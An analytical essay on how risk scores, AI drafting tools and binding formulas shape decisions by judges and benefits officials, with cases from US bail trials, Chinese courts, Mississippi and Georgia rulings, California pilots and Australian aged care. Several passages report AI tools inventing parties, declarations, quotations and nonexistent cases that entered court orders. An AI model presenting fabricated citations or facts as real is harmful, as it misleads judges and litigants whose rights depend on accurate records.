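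The trial may still understate the PSA's effect in a court that shows it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* simulates this problem with the trial's data. A judge who decides half her cases without the PSA also keeps practising making decisions without it, which she might not do if she saw it in every case.

### What judges follow instead

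Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research mainly from 2010 to 2025 and conclude that it does not suggest judges rely too much on scores. This is compatible with Albright's finding of a 30 to 40 per cent increase in release without money bail. So few people near the cut-off had been getting such release that the increase amounts to only about five or six in every hundred. The recommendation could matter a great deal to those people while leaving most decisions unchanged.

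The wider evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. One analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe combined 22 observational studies and found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review also draws overwhelmingly on American courts, where the tools were mostly advisory and judges could depart from them easily, so it can't show how judges would behave if departing were harder.

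A judge who resists a score may not be weighing the whole file either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges said they considered many factors in setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A score may have little effect in such a court because the judge already has a default supplied by someone else. She has not ceded her authority to the machine, but a defendant with something new to say may be no better off than if she followed the score.

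Calculation errors in sentencing guidelines show that a recommendation can influence judges even when they have plenty of other information. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of these guidelines, which convert facts about an offence and an offender into a recommended sentence. Bushway and colleagues compared otherwise similar cases and found that when officials miscalculated the recommendation, making it too high or too low, the error changed the sentences judges imposed. The judges could have redone the calculations, but evidently some did not. The guidelines involved no machine learning, but the errors worked like an experiment because they changed the recommendation without changing the facts of the case.

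### Alerts in Chinese courts

Some Chinese courts use software that compares the sentence a judge has drafted with those in similar past cases and alerts her if the gap is large. In some courts the alert also goes to her superiors. This order has an advantage over showing her a number at the start, because she has to reach her own view before she sees what other judges did.

The written duty to explain a departure is narrower than the alerts might suggest. The Supreme People's Court selects certain cases, called guiding cases, as models for others. Under guiding opinions it issued in 2020, if a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must say in her judgment whether she followed it and why. If a party cites some other similar case, she can respond less formally. Press reports in 2022 described a much stronger rule, under which a judge who rejected the software's recommendation had to file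 a written explanation. But in December that year the Supreme People's Court said in opinions on judicial AI that AI outputs are for reference only and that AI may not replace judges in making decisions.

Even without a formal duty, an alert that reaches a superior could discourage a judge from departing from the average. She may be confident that a lighter sentence is right but still want to avoid discussing it with the person who assesses her work. If she moves her draft towards the average, her sentence joins the past cases that the software uses for the next judge. Sentences that were already too harsh could then look increasingly normal. The American trials can't show how often this happens, because their judges risked much less by disagreeing.

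### When disagreement becomes expensive

Finding a reason to depart from the default also takes more effort in some courts than in others. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from papers alone. They see the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal history they choose to look up online. In a random share of cases, they also see the PSA. At a hearing, a defence lawyer might tell the judge that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital, but a Utah judge would be unlikely to learn this before making her first decision. She has much the same legal power to depart from the default as a judge at a hearing, but less evidence that could justify doing so.

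Removing a default can have large effects too. Albright cites research by David Hausman on US immigration authorities, whose software had recommended releasing some detainees. After the authorities removed those recommendations, the release rate fell by half. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole fall. The research also concerns immigration officials rather than judges.

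The clearest evidence that judges weigh the personal risk of departing from a recommendation comes from those who have to win elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections, when a released defendant's crime could damage a judge's campaign. Although their legal powers stayed the same, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. The extra detention made little difference to how often defendants missed court or were rearrested.

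## Rulings drafted by machine: adopting reasons one did not form

A judge who follows a risk score still has to explain her decision herself. If a language model drafts the ruling, she receives the explanation along with the result and may only need to sign it.

Written reasons let the losing party see why he lost and let an appeal court check the argument. An accurate draft from a machine can do both. But writing also tests the judge's conclusion, because she may find as she sets out her reasons that they don't support it. Machine drafting rarely exposes this problem, since a language model can usually write a fluent ruling for either side. A persuasive draft is therefore weak evidence of which side should win.

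### Testing a draft or signing it

Judges often decide cases for reasons that someone else thought of, taking arguments from lawyers, earlier judgments and their own staff. This is not wrong in itself. A mathematician who checks every step of a colleague's proof has the same grounds for believing the theorem as the colleague does, while one who reads only the theorem is trusting the colleague.

Suppose police search a car and find a gun. The driver asks the court to exclude the gun as evidence, saying he never agreed to the search. A language model drafts a six-page ruling against him on the ground that he consented. One judge reads the officer's body-camera transcript and finds that the driver said "go ahead". She looks up the precedents, reads the defence brief for anything the draft left out, and signs. Another judge skims the draft and signs it. Their rulings are identical. But if the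 transcript had instead shown the driver asking "do I have a choice?", the first judge would have had to reconsider, while the second would still have signed the draft.

A judge adopts reasons, rather than merely signing them, if she understands them, has checked them against the record and the law, and would have changed the ruling if they had failed the check. This applies the earlier definition of displaced authority to reasoning as well as results. An outsider usually can't tell from a finished ruling whether the judge adopted the reasons or merely signed them, unless the ruling contains errors so plain that anyone who checked would have caught them.

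### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

In April 2025, Mississippi passed H.B. 1193, a law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public education. A group of teachers, students, parents and activists sued, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. On 20 July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing it.

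Much of what the order contained was false. PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile column that quotes the later appeal ruling, counts eleven plaintiffs and two defendants in the order who were not in the complaint. Wingate's order also cited declarations (formal written statements of evidence) from four people who did not exist or had taken no part in the case. It included invented quotations from the law and described programs at three colleges that the law had supposedly already ended.

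The state's lawyers asked Wingate to correct the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. On 23 July he replaced it and removed the original from public view. He later called the errors "clerical" and ruled that the court had no obligation to explain them (Smith, 2025, *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*). In August he granted a preliminary injunction to block parts of the law until the final ruling, and made the corrected restraining order part of it.

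Wingate explained the errors in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him a letter listing them. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information about the case. He said his chambers had mistakenly issued an early draft that had skipped the several levels of review drafts normally went through. He had since arranged for a second clerk to review every draft and for staff to attach printed copies of all the cases cited.

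On this account, Wingate had not tested the order that bound the state from 20 July. In *Pintarich*, an Australian court held that a letter whose contents no official had considered did not convey a decision. But Wingate treated the result as sound and only the text as defective. That makes sense if he had decided to block the law before the clerk drafted anything, but he does not say in his letter when or how he reached his conclusion.

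### Whether the invented facts mattered

Wingate said that his staff had failed to confirm information and that the mistakes were not "errors in core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits". The plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, made a similar argument on 31 August 2026 before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. He said the use of AI was serious, but "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

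McDuff may well be right. Nothing in Wingate's account suggests that Perplexity proposed the result, and Wingate ruled for the plaintiffs again in August. If he would have blocked the law whatever the clerk's draft contained, the decision to block it was still his. But for three days, the court's official record named the parties and described the evidence as the software had.

A judge who says that false facts did not affect his reasoning could mean either that they did not lead him to his conclusion, which nobody else can verify, or that the conclusion is justified without them. Wingate could have shown the second by explaining why the remaining evidence was enough. That explanation would have mattered because people who ask for an emergency order generally have to show that they are likely to suffer serious harm without it, and claims that colleges had already closed programs and told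 staff to avoid certain topics are evidence of such harm.

At the hearing, one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). On 22 October the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. In his opinion, quoted at length in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), Judge Jerry Smith complained that Wingate never explained why he had included material he now considered irrelevant, or why the order was justified without it. Smith thought that simply deleting the false material suggested Wingate would find it hard to set aside the views he had based on it, and that embarrassment might also tempt him to prove he had been right.

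Smith's complaint about the missing explanation is convincing, since Wingate had several chances to give one. Smith's inference about Wingate's state of mind is weaker, because a judge with good independent grounds might also have deleted the false passages and kept the rest. Smith also couldn't tell whose reasoning he was criticising. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to satisfy a policy agenda. The only AI use Wingate had acknowledged was for the July draft, so the legal analysis in the injunction may have been written without AI.

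The decision doesn't establish that a machine's errors are enough by themselves to invalidate a ruling, because Smith also found that Wingate had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments and had misapplied the law on injunctions. An appeal court could vacate an injunction for those reasons even if the judge had written it without a machine. The panel's third member, Judge Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the last paragraph of the opinion, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). That paragraph vacates the ruling and reassigns the case because of "extraordinarily grave errors", but omits the harsher remarks about Wingate and his AI agent. When the panel ruled, the plaintiffs still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

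The corrected order is more troubling than the original mistake because it still cited a Fourth Circuit decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. Local reporters had written in July 2025 that Wingate's ruling referred to cases that didn't seem to exist, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order* (2025) noted at the time. In August 2026, the appeal judges were still reviewing an injunction that rested partly on an invented case. Knowing that a document contains machine errors does not ensure that a reviewer will find them all, since a federal judge's chambers corrected this order with that warning and still missed one.

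Other judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained made-up citations after an intern had used generative AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Like Wingate, he said the opinion had not gone through the usual review. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research and had drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases. A rule requiring judges to check their clerks' work would not have caught this error, because the judge did the work himself.

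### Reasons that a party supplies

American trial judges often have one side's lawyer write a proposed order, which they can then edit or sign. A judge who bans AI from her own chambers may still receive machine-written reasons this way, possibly without knowing it.

This appears to have happened in Georgia. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for chasing and fatally shooting a driver who had been involved in a hit-and-run. In September 2025 a trial judge denied her a new trial in an order that seems to have come largely from the prosecution. During her appeal in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, that the order contained at least five citations to cases that don't exist. At least five more citations were to cases that did not support the point, including three invented quotations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice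 presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026).

Leslie replied that she had prepared an order but that someone had revised it, and she did not believe the citations were hers. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were already in her brief opposing a new trial. The court gave her office ten days to explain nine of the citations. Leslie had not said at the hearing that anyone used AI, but Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, thought there was no other explanation. He argued that lawyers sometimes misread a case or quote it out of context, but don't invent quotations.

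The state's proposed order ran to 37 pages and the judge's final order to 33, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). Some of the difference may be formatting, but Leslie said the order had been revised. Edits show that someone worked on the wording, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone tested the reasons. The judge, or someone working for him, could shorten the order without looking up the cases it relied on.

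Judges signed lawyers' drafts too readily long before language models existed, and a prosecutor's draft has a bias that a neutral machine's might not. But a lawyer who cited a case had normally found it somewhere, so a busy judge could at least assume that it existed. Because of AI, she can no longer safely assume this about any document, even one from a lawyer who has always been reliable.

Peterson's complaint also covers errors that differ in how hard they are to detect. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. If a draft omits the losing side's best point, every sentence in it may be true, and a judge will notice the omission only by reading what that side filed. The scandals reported in newspapers are therefore likely to overrepresent the errors that are easiest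 to find. Better models and automatic citation checks may eliminate invented cases without making judges any more likely to test the rest of the reasoning.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

Wingate's clerk used a tool made for the general public. Learned Hand, a company named after an American judge, sells one for courts. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told CalMatters that the only solution to court backlogs is to give "every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk". The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

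Two large California courts began trying it out in 2026. Their arrangements differ considerably:

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main uses, according to court officials | Research, summaries of motions, help with drafting tentative rulings | Research memos; no tentative rulings |
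| Possible expansion | The contract has a plan to test criminal, family and probate cases | Officials have set no criteria for expansion |

The Los Angeles contract allows the court to use the tool on requests to exclude evidence in criminal trials, like the driver's in the earlier example, and on challenges by people already convicted. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable extending it.

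Officials' descriptions of the current use are hard to reconcile. Slayton said that the six judges and their attorneys were using the tool partly to help draft tentative rulings, which judges issue before a hearing so that lawyers know what to argue against. A court spokesperson said that testing used only motions that judges had already decided, and that the court was months or years away from introducing such a tool. According to Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI* (2026), Judge Lawrence Riff, who supervises the civil division, said in June 2026 of the fear that judges were using generative AI to draft orders, "It is not true."

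All these statements could be accurate if the judges draft practice rulings on old motions and never send them to anyone. But the contract permits testing on live cases, and neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about the testing. Litigants can't easily find out for themselves, because both courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. A judge who adds one paragraph to a ten-page machine draft doesn't have to disclose the AI's role. Unlike people who sign up for openly automated arbitration, people with cases in a public court haven't agreed to let a machine write the reasons.

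Nobody has a good count of how many judges work this way. CalMatters asked California's trial courts for their records, and roughly a dozen of the 51 that responded said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. These answers cover tools the courts have officially adopted, not a clerk's use of a public chatbot on her own. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented nearly 90 cases involving AI mistakes in California courts since August 2024, but most involve lawyers or people representing themselves, and his list includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

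### Getting stuck on the first draft

An anonymous Los Angeles judge worried that courts would use a machine's draft as a reference point "and then get stuck to that initial analysis". Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay close to an initial figure or opinion. Anchoring differs from automation bias because a human clerk's draft could have the same effect.

The judge was thinking of California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe racial bias affected. At a lunch in March, two senior judges had said that the tool might one day draft tentative decisions on whether these petitions should go forward, according to a judge who was there. Slayton and Klapper denied that the court planned this, though the court later confirmed that the contract would allow it.

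Anchoring would be especially dangerous when a court first reviews a prisoner's petition. In a civil case, lawyers can attack a tentative ruling at the hearing and point out what it missed. A prisoner often files his petition alone, and the court appoints a lawyer for him only if it finds that the petition may have merit. If the judge gave too much weight to a draft that found no merit, a lawyer might never read the petition closely enough to object.

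Testing on old motions protects litigants, but it can't show whether judges anchor on the drafts. Suppose the tool writes rulings for 100 old motions and reaches the same result as the judge in 90. This measures how often they agree when the judge hasn't seen the draft, but not what she would have done in the other ten if she had. If she would have followed the draft in eight of them, agreement in similar live cases would rise to 98 per cent, and the court might wrongly conclude that the tool had improved.

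Old motions would, however, suit the kind of counterfactual test suggested earlier for sentencing. Judges would receive at random either a draft that grants a colleague's old motion or an equally good one that denies it. A court could never do this with live motions. None of the descriptions of the Los Angeles pilot mention such a test. The court said it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and "judge-ready writing". These standards concern the quality of the draft, but judges may be least likely to check a draft that looks ready to sign.

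### How far an AI tool resembles a law clerk

The best argument for these tools is the comparison with clerks, who already draft many opinions. Few people think that a judge who edits and signs a clerk's draft has abdicated her role. If the judge reviews the text and takes responsibility for it, who or what wrote it may not seem to matter. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit quoted with approval Grassley's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Defenders of the tools can accept this, since a clerk must not be a substitute for the judge's legal judgment either.

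The judge is formally answerable for the ruling whether a clerk or a program drafts it. Wingate accepted this when he wrote, "It is my job to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". But a clerk also answers to the judge. Wingate said he had taken action over his clerk's conduct, and a clerk who knows that citing an invented case could end her career has a strong reason to look up each case. A program faces no such consequence. Its supplier could lose a contract, but that gives the supplier an interest in the tool's general record more than in any one prisoner's petition.

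Judges are also less accountable than the argument assumes. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 for relying on AI to write much of a brief without verifying it. The same court severely criticised Wingate and took the case away from him, fifteen months after his order. Vance and Bose observe that judges face little accountability when they make the kind of mistake they punish lawyers for. The threat of consequences can do little to make judges check their drafts when nobody appeals the rulings.

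A judge can also ask a clerk why the draft doesn't discuss the defendant's second argument, and learn that the clerk thought it was hopeless or forgot it. A language model will answer the same question, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how the draft was produced. The judge is better off asking the model for the passage in the file that supports a claim, because she can check that herself, as the law students reviewing default judgments could.

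Klapper argues that the machine has an advantage here because people can test it, though he told CalMatters, "I'm not saying my machine isn't even biased". He is right that a court could submit the same motion a hundred times, changing only the defendant's name, and count how often the result differed. A clerk given the same test would notice the repetition. But the advantage depends on someone running the tests and letting others see them, and Learned Hand's results remain unpublished. Even a complete set of results would describe only the tool's general tendencies, and a judge with one draft in front of her would still need to know whether that draft is right.

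The comparison is weakest on who has read the record. A judge with a heavy caseload can rely on a clerk's draft partly because she assumes that the clerk has read the file. If the clerk instead edits a program's summary of the file, it may be that no person has read it, and the judge would not know that her assumption was false. Something like this seems to have happened in Mississippi. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity to summarise the public record of the case, and the draft included statements from people who were not in that record. Anyone who had read the complaint would have known that it did not name eleven of the plaintiffs listed in the draft.

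The research attorneys who check default judgments in Los Angeles can also be superficial readers, because they have too little time to read whole files. A tool that goes through every page might find things they miss. That is a good reason to give them the tool as a second check, but not to let it write the ruling, because an attorney who starts from the tool's draft may read even less of the file than she does now.

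The comparison also assumes that judges handle their clerks' drafts properly. A judge who signs whatever her clerk gives her is no different from the judge with the sealed envelopes, and replacing the clerk with software does not change that. Software could, however, spread a mistake to more judges. A clerk who misunderstands the rule on consent to car searches misleads one judge until someone corrects the mistake. If a program that every court in a state uses makes the same error, hundreds of judges may receive it in the same week, and the appeal judges who could correct them may be reading summaries from the same program.

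## Discretion removed: how benefit assessments come to bind officials

Unlike a judge, who can discard a machine's draft and write her own, many benefits officials must accept a machine's assessment because a rule or a piece of software has removed their discretion.

A caseworker has discretion when she has the legal power to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. For example, a statute might allow her to stop a claimant's payment when he misses an appointment. If the statute instead requires her to stop the payment, she has no discretion, although she may still need good judgement to decide whether he really missed the appointment. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by the rules around it.

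Officials can lose discretion in at least four ways. Legislation can make a formula's result binding. Officials can have a choice but hardly ever use it. Programmers can omit from the software a choice that the law allows. An agency can also issue decisions without any official looking at the case. The claimant may get much the same letter each time, but the remedies differ. For example, a new law would help officials bound by a formula, but not those who already have a choice and lack the time to use it.

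### From an interview to a level of funding

In Australian home care, where the formula's result is binding, assessors follow the Integrated Assessment Tool in their interviews. It includes 11 clinically validated questionnaires, which they use as needed. One algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. Another rates the urgency of the case, which affects how long the person waits.

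The funding calculation has three layers, according to internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). The first is what the person can do without help. The second is how far they already get the help they need, so two people who can't shower alone might end up at different levels if one lives with a daughter who helps. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than similar ones. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but they don't contain the regression equations (weighted sums fitted to data) that the third depends on.

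Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low costs a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level. At an illustrative rate of A$100 an hour, that is a loss of between about one and nearly four hours of help a week.

### What the trial could show

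The department began a three-month trial of the tool in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments and, in its first year, would not directly set anyone's funding. The firm did not examine the model itself, and said it was "out of scope" to judge whether the system would work well enough to remove the human from the funding decision. It considered it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it affect anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

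The trial also produced less evidence about some conditions than its total number of participants suggests. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most 660 people, completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants didn't meet the criteria for those questionnaires. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

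By October 2025, the department was using the trial to argue that the algorithm would get the right result, a question its reviewers had declined to consider. Staff had prepared replies for assessors who might object to losing their clinical judgement and ask how anyone knew the algorithm would be right. The reply began by citing the trial's 22,000 assessments. It also mentioned the assessors' own skill in filling in the tool and promised regular monitoring.

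Even a flawless trial of this kind would mostly have shown how assessors fill in a form. Researchers would have to follow people placed at level 4 to learn whether it gives them enough help. The Hindustan Times article, which is openly critical of the tool, reports no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The department has since cited more than 200,000 further assessments that informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). These could reveal rare combinations of answers that the trial missed, but if they too record only what assessors entered and what the tool produced, they can't show whether the help was enough.

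### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected to be able to correct the algorithm. HelloCare (2026) reports that officials had told them they could, but that they lost this power without consultation or announcement when the new home-care program began in November 2025. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what had become of it. The department told the organisations that employ assessors very late. Its papers include notes for phone calls to them on the eve of the change, and an email, planned for 31 October, announcing a new manual that took effect the next day.

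The software still has an override button. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or certain kinds of short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and the program then prompts them for a reason. But the department's instructions forbid using it to move someone from ongoing level 3 to level 4. Officials planned to monitor such overrides and raise them with assessors' employers when managing those employers' contracts. The software alone therefore gives the false impression that assessors are free to depart from the formula.

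The department gave a legal reason for the change. Under the Aged Care Act, the delegate who approves a person's funding level must choose it by the method in the Rules, and the department reads section 81-10 of the Rules as permitting only the algorithm's level. If that reading is correct, the delegate has no discretion over the level, so the person whose funding she approves can't rely on the rule against fettering discretion.

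The machine still seems to displace human authority, because the legislature has not decided applicants' levels in the way it decides the outcome when a statute requires release for a minor offence. Legislators who pass such a statute know what will happen to anyone charged with that offence. But nobody could work out an applicant's level with certainty from the Aged Care Rules, because the Rules omit the equations that finish the calculation. The Act still names the delegate as the person who decides the level, but the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) is closer to what happens in practice when it describes the tool as a system "designed to make decisions about an older person's needs".

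Assessors still use professional judgement in the interview. When results looked wrong, the department blamed the people who had entered the answers, and The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accused it of inconsistency. The department is partly right, since a wrong answer can easily produce a wrong level. But an assessor may answer every question correctly and still believe the result is too low. She can then accept it or go back and change an answer, for example by falsely recording that a man who walks slowly can't walk without help. The rule gives a conscientious assessor a reason to exaggerate, and if many did so, the department could no longer rely on its data to monitor the algorithm. There is no public count of how often this happens.

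### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced in April 2026 that he would look into the tool. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), from the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, warned that he might miss the main problem if he studied only the complaints and not the algorithm.

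In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his finding that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He thought the department might still not understand the legal framework it had created.

Some of his findings undermine the department's main evidence. The trials and consultations it cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, nobody had held meaningful consultations on the current tool. The department had also failed to check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This matters more when the formula is binding, because nobody later in the process can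 correct a level based on an unqualified assessor's answers.

Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions make sense, because the calculation is simple enough for an expert to follow but outsiders didn't have all of it. The department published more information on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the algorithm began to bind assessors. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

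The charity's warning was partly right. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often people got the wrong one. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that many results were inappropriate. That is a serious finding about the cases he saw, but people with reasonable results rarely complain. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case shows the harm a mistaken priority could do, though one case can't show how common mistakes are.

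Among his ten recommendations, Anderson asked for legislation that would let a person replace a clinically inappropriate result. Accounts differ on who would have this power. EconoTimes names the delegates who approve the level, while Orange City Life and SocialMag name the assessors. This matters because the assessor has met the applicant, while the delegate normally has only the file. A delegate with the legal power to raise a level might still have no evidence for doing so.

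In November, a Senate committee also called for human intervention at the point of assessment, which would let the clinician who meets the person override the algorithm. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, this was one of 19 recommendations in an interim report, and senators from several parties criticised the algorithms for underestimating people's needs. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, writes that the committee also blamed faulty scoring for severe delays in care. Scoring can explain only part of the delay, because on 30 June more than 106,000 people were waiting for a level of help that officials had already approved, and an override would not have created more places for them.

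An earlier bill to restore the override passed the Senate in 2026 but stalled after Labor, the governing party, moved to shut down debate on it, according to Aged Care Insite. The ministers responsible accept that the system "isn't always getting it right". They have promised an independent review in the first half of 2027 and since July have offered a narrower escalation route for complex cases. The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation of an override.

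### When a binding rule treats like cases alike

The government's main defence of the formula is consistency. Money for home care is limited, and the department argues that people with similar needs should get similar amounts wherever they live and whoever assesses them.

This is a good argument, and the evidence from courts supports it. Judges in Kentucky overrode release recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Aged care assessors with discretion might unintentionally be more generous to people with articulate children or good English. When the budget is fixed, adding to one person's package leaves less for others. A binding formula also protects assessors from families who press them to change a result.

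The formula guarantees only that people with the same recorded answers get the same level. Any formula would do that, including one that set the level by the first letter of a person's surname. To treat like cases alike, the formula also needs answers that capture the facts that matter. Suppose two women both need some help to dress. One has an old hip injury that has not changed for years, and the other has motor neurone disease and may lose the use of her hands within months. If their recorded answers are the same, the formula gives them the same level even though their cases are not alike.

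Assessors also have to record the same facts in the same way. Suppose the line between two levels falls at seven points, and two assessors visit the same man. They agree on everything except dressing, for which one gives him two points and the other gives him one. His total is seven or six depending on the assessor, and the difference could be worth A$10,000 a year in care. Removing the override does not fix this, because the assessors' judgements differ in the interview, before the formula is applied.

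Letting assessors override the formula could make results look less consistent while making them more accurate. Imagine 100 people with identical answers, of whom 80 need level 4 and 20 need level 5. The formula puts them all at level 4 and is wrong about 20. Assessors might correctly raise 12 of those 20 and needlessly raise five of the other 80. That would leave 13 errors instead of 20, although people with the same answers would receive different amounts. If the assessors were less perceptive, and correctly raised only four people but needlessly raised ten, there would be 26 errors and the formula would be the better choice.

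The department could test whether assessors are perceptive enough without changing anyone's funding. It could ask assessors to record the level they would choose before showing them the algorithm's result, then have independent clinicians examine a random sample of the cases where the two differ. The results would be useful to both sides of the argument in Parliament.

The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest when the relevant facts are few and easy to check. If a pension starts at 67, a birth certificate is enough to establish who gets it, and an official's opinion would add nothing except a chance of favouritism. The case is much weaker when a benefit depends on how much help a frail person needs, since a form is unlikely to cover everything that affects the answer. In those cases, an agency could still use the formula as a starting point, require a written reason for each departure,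 and compare how often different assessors depart from it.

### Polish clerks who rarely changed a profile

From 2014, local job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software scored their answers in a computer-based interview for how far they were from the labour market and how ready they were to return to it. The profile determined which kinds of help the job centre could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software scored as furthest from work, could get very little of the usual support. Officials could override the profile, a power that Australian assessors want, but they rarely did.

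Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. He attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

An override rate this low doesn't measure how often the clerks accepted profiles they disagreed with. Niklas's explanations suggest that they sometimes did, because a clerk who fears her supervisor or has no time to think about a profile will accept some doubtful ones. A belief in the tool's objectivity is harder to interpret, since a clerk who thinks the tool is reliable may have few doubts.

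The figure could also miss some resistance. A clerk who wanted a client to have a different profile might get it by choosing different answers during the interview and then accepting the result. Researchers who count only formal overrides would record her as deferential, even though she had settled the outcome herself. The same could happen in Australian home care, where assessors can now change the level only by changing the answers.

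In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have used a statute, not just a ministerial regulation, to specify what data job centres collected for profiling. The government abolished the profiling system the following year. The ruling concerned personal data, so it did not decide whether the clerks had been making the decisions.

### A choice missing from the software

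Australia requires unemployed people on income support to complete activities known as mutual obligations, and penalises those who don't through the Targeted Compliance Framework. Before cancelling a payment, an official had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse for failing to meet an obligation. In 2022 Parliament also gave officials discretion over whether to cancel even when they found no reasonable excuse.

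For more than two years, the software kept cancelling payments without that step. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that officials "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration". Suppose a man has no good excuse for missing an appointment but will lose his flat if his payments stop. After the 2022 change, an official could have taken the flat into account, but she had no occasion to, because the software cancelled his payment as soon as she recorded that he had no excuse.

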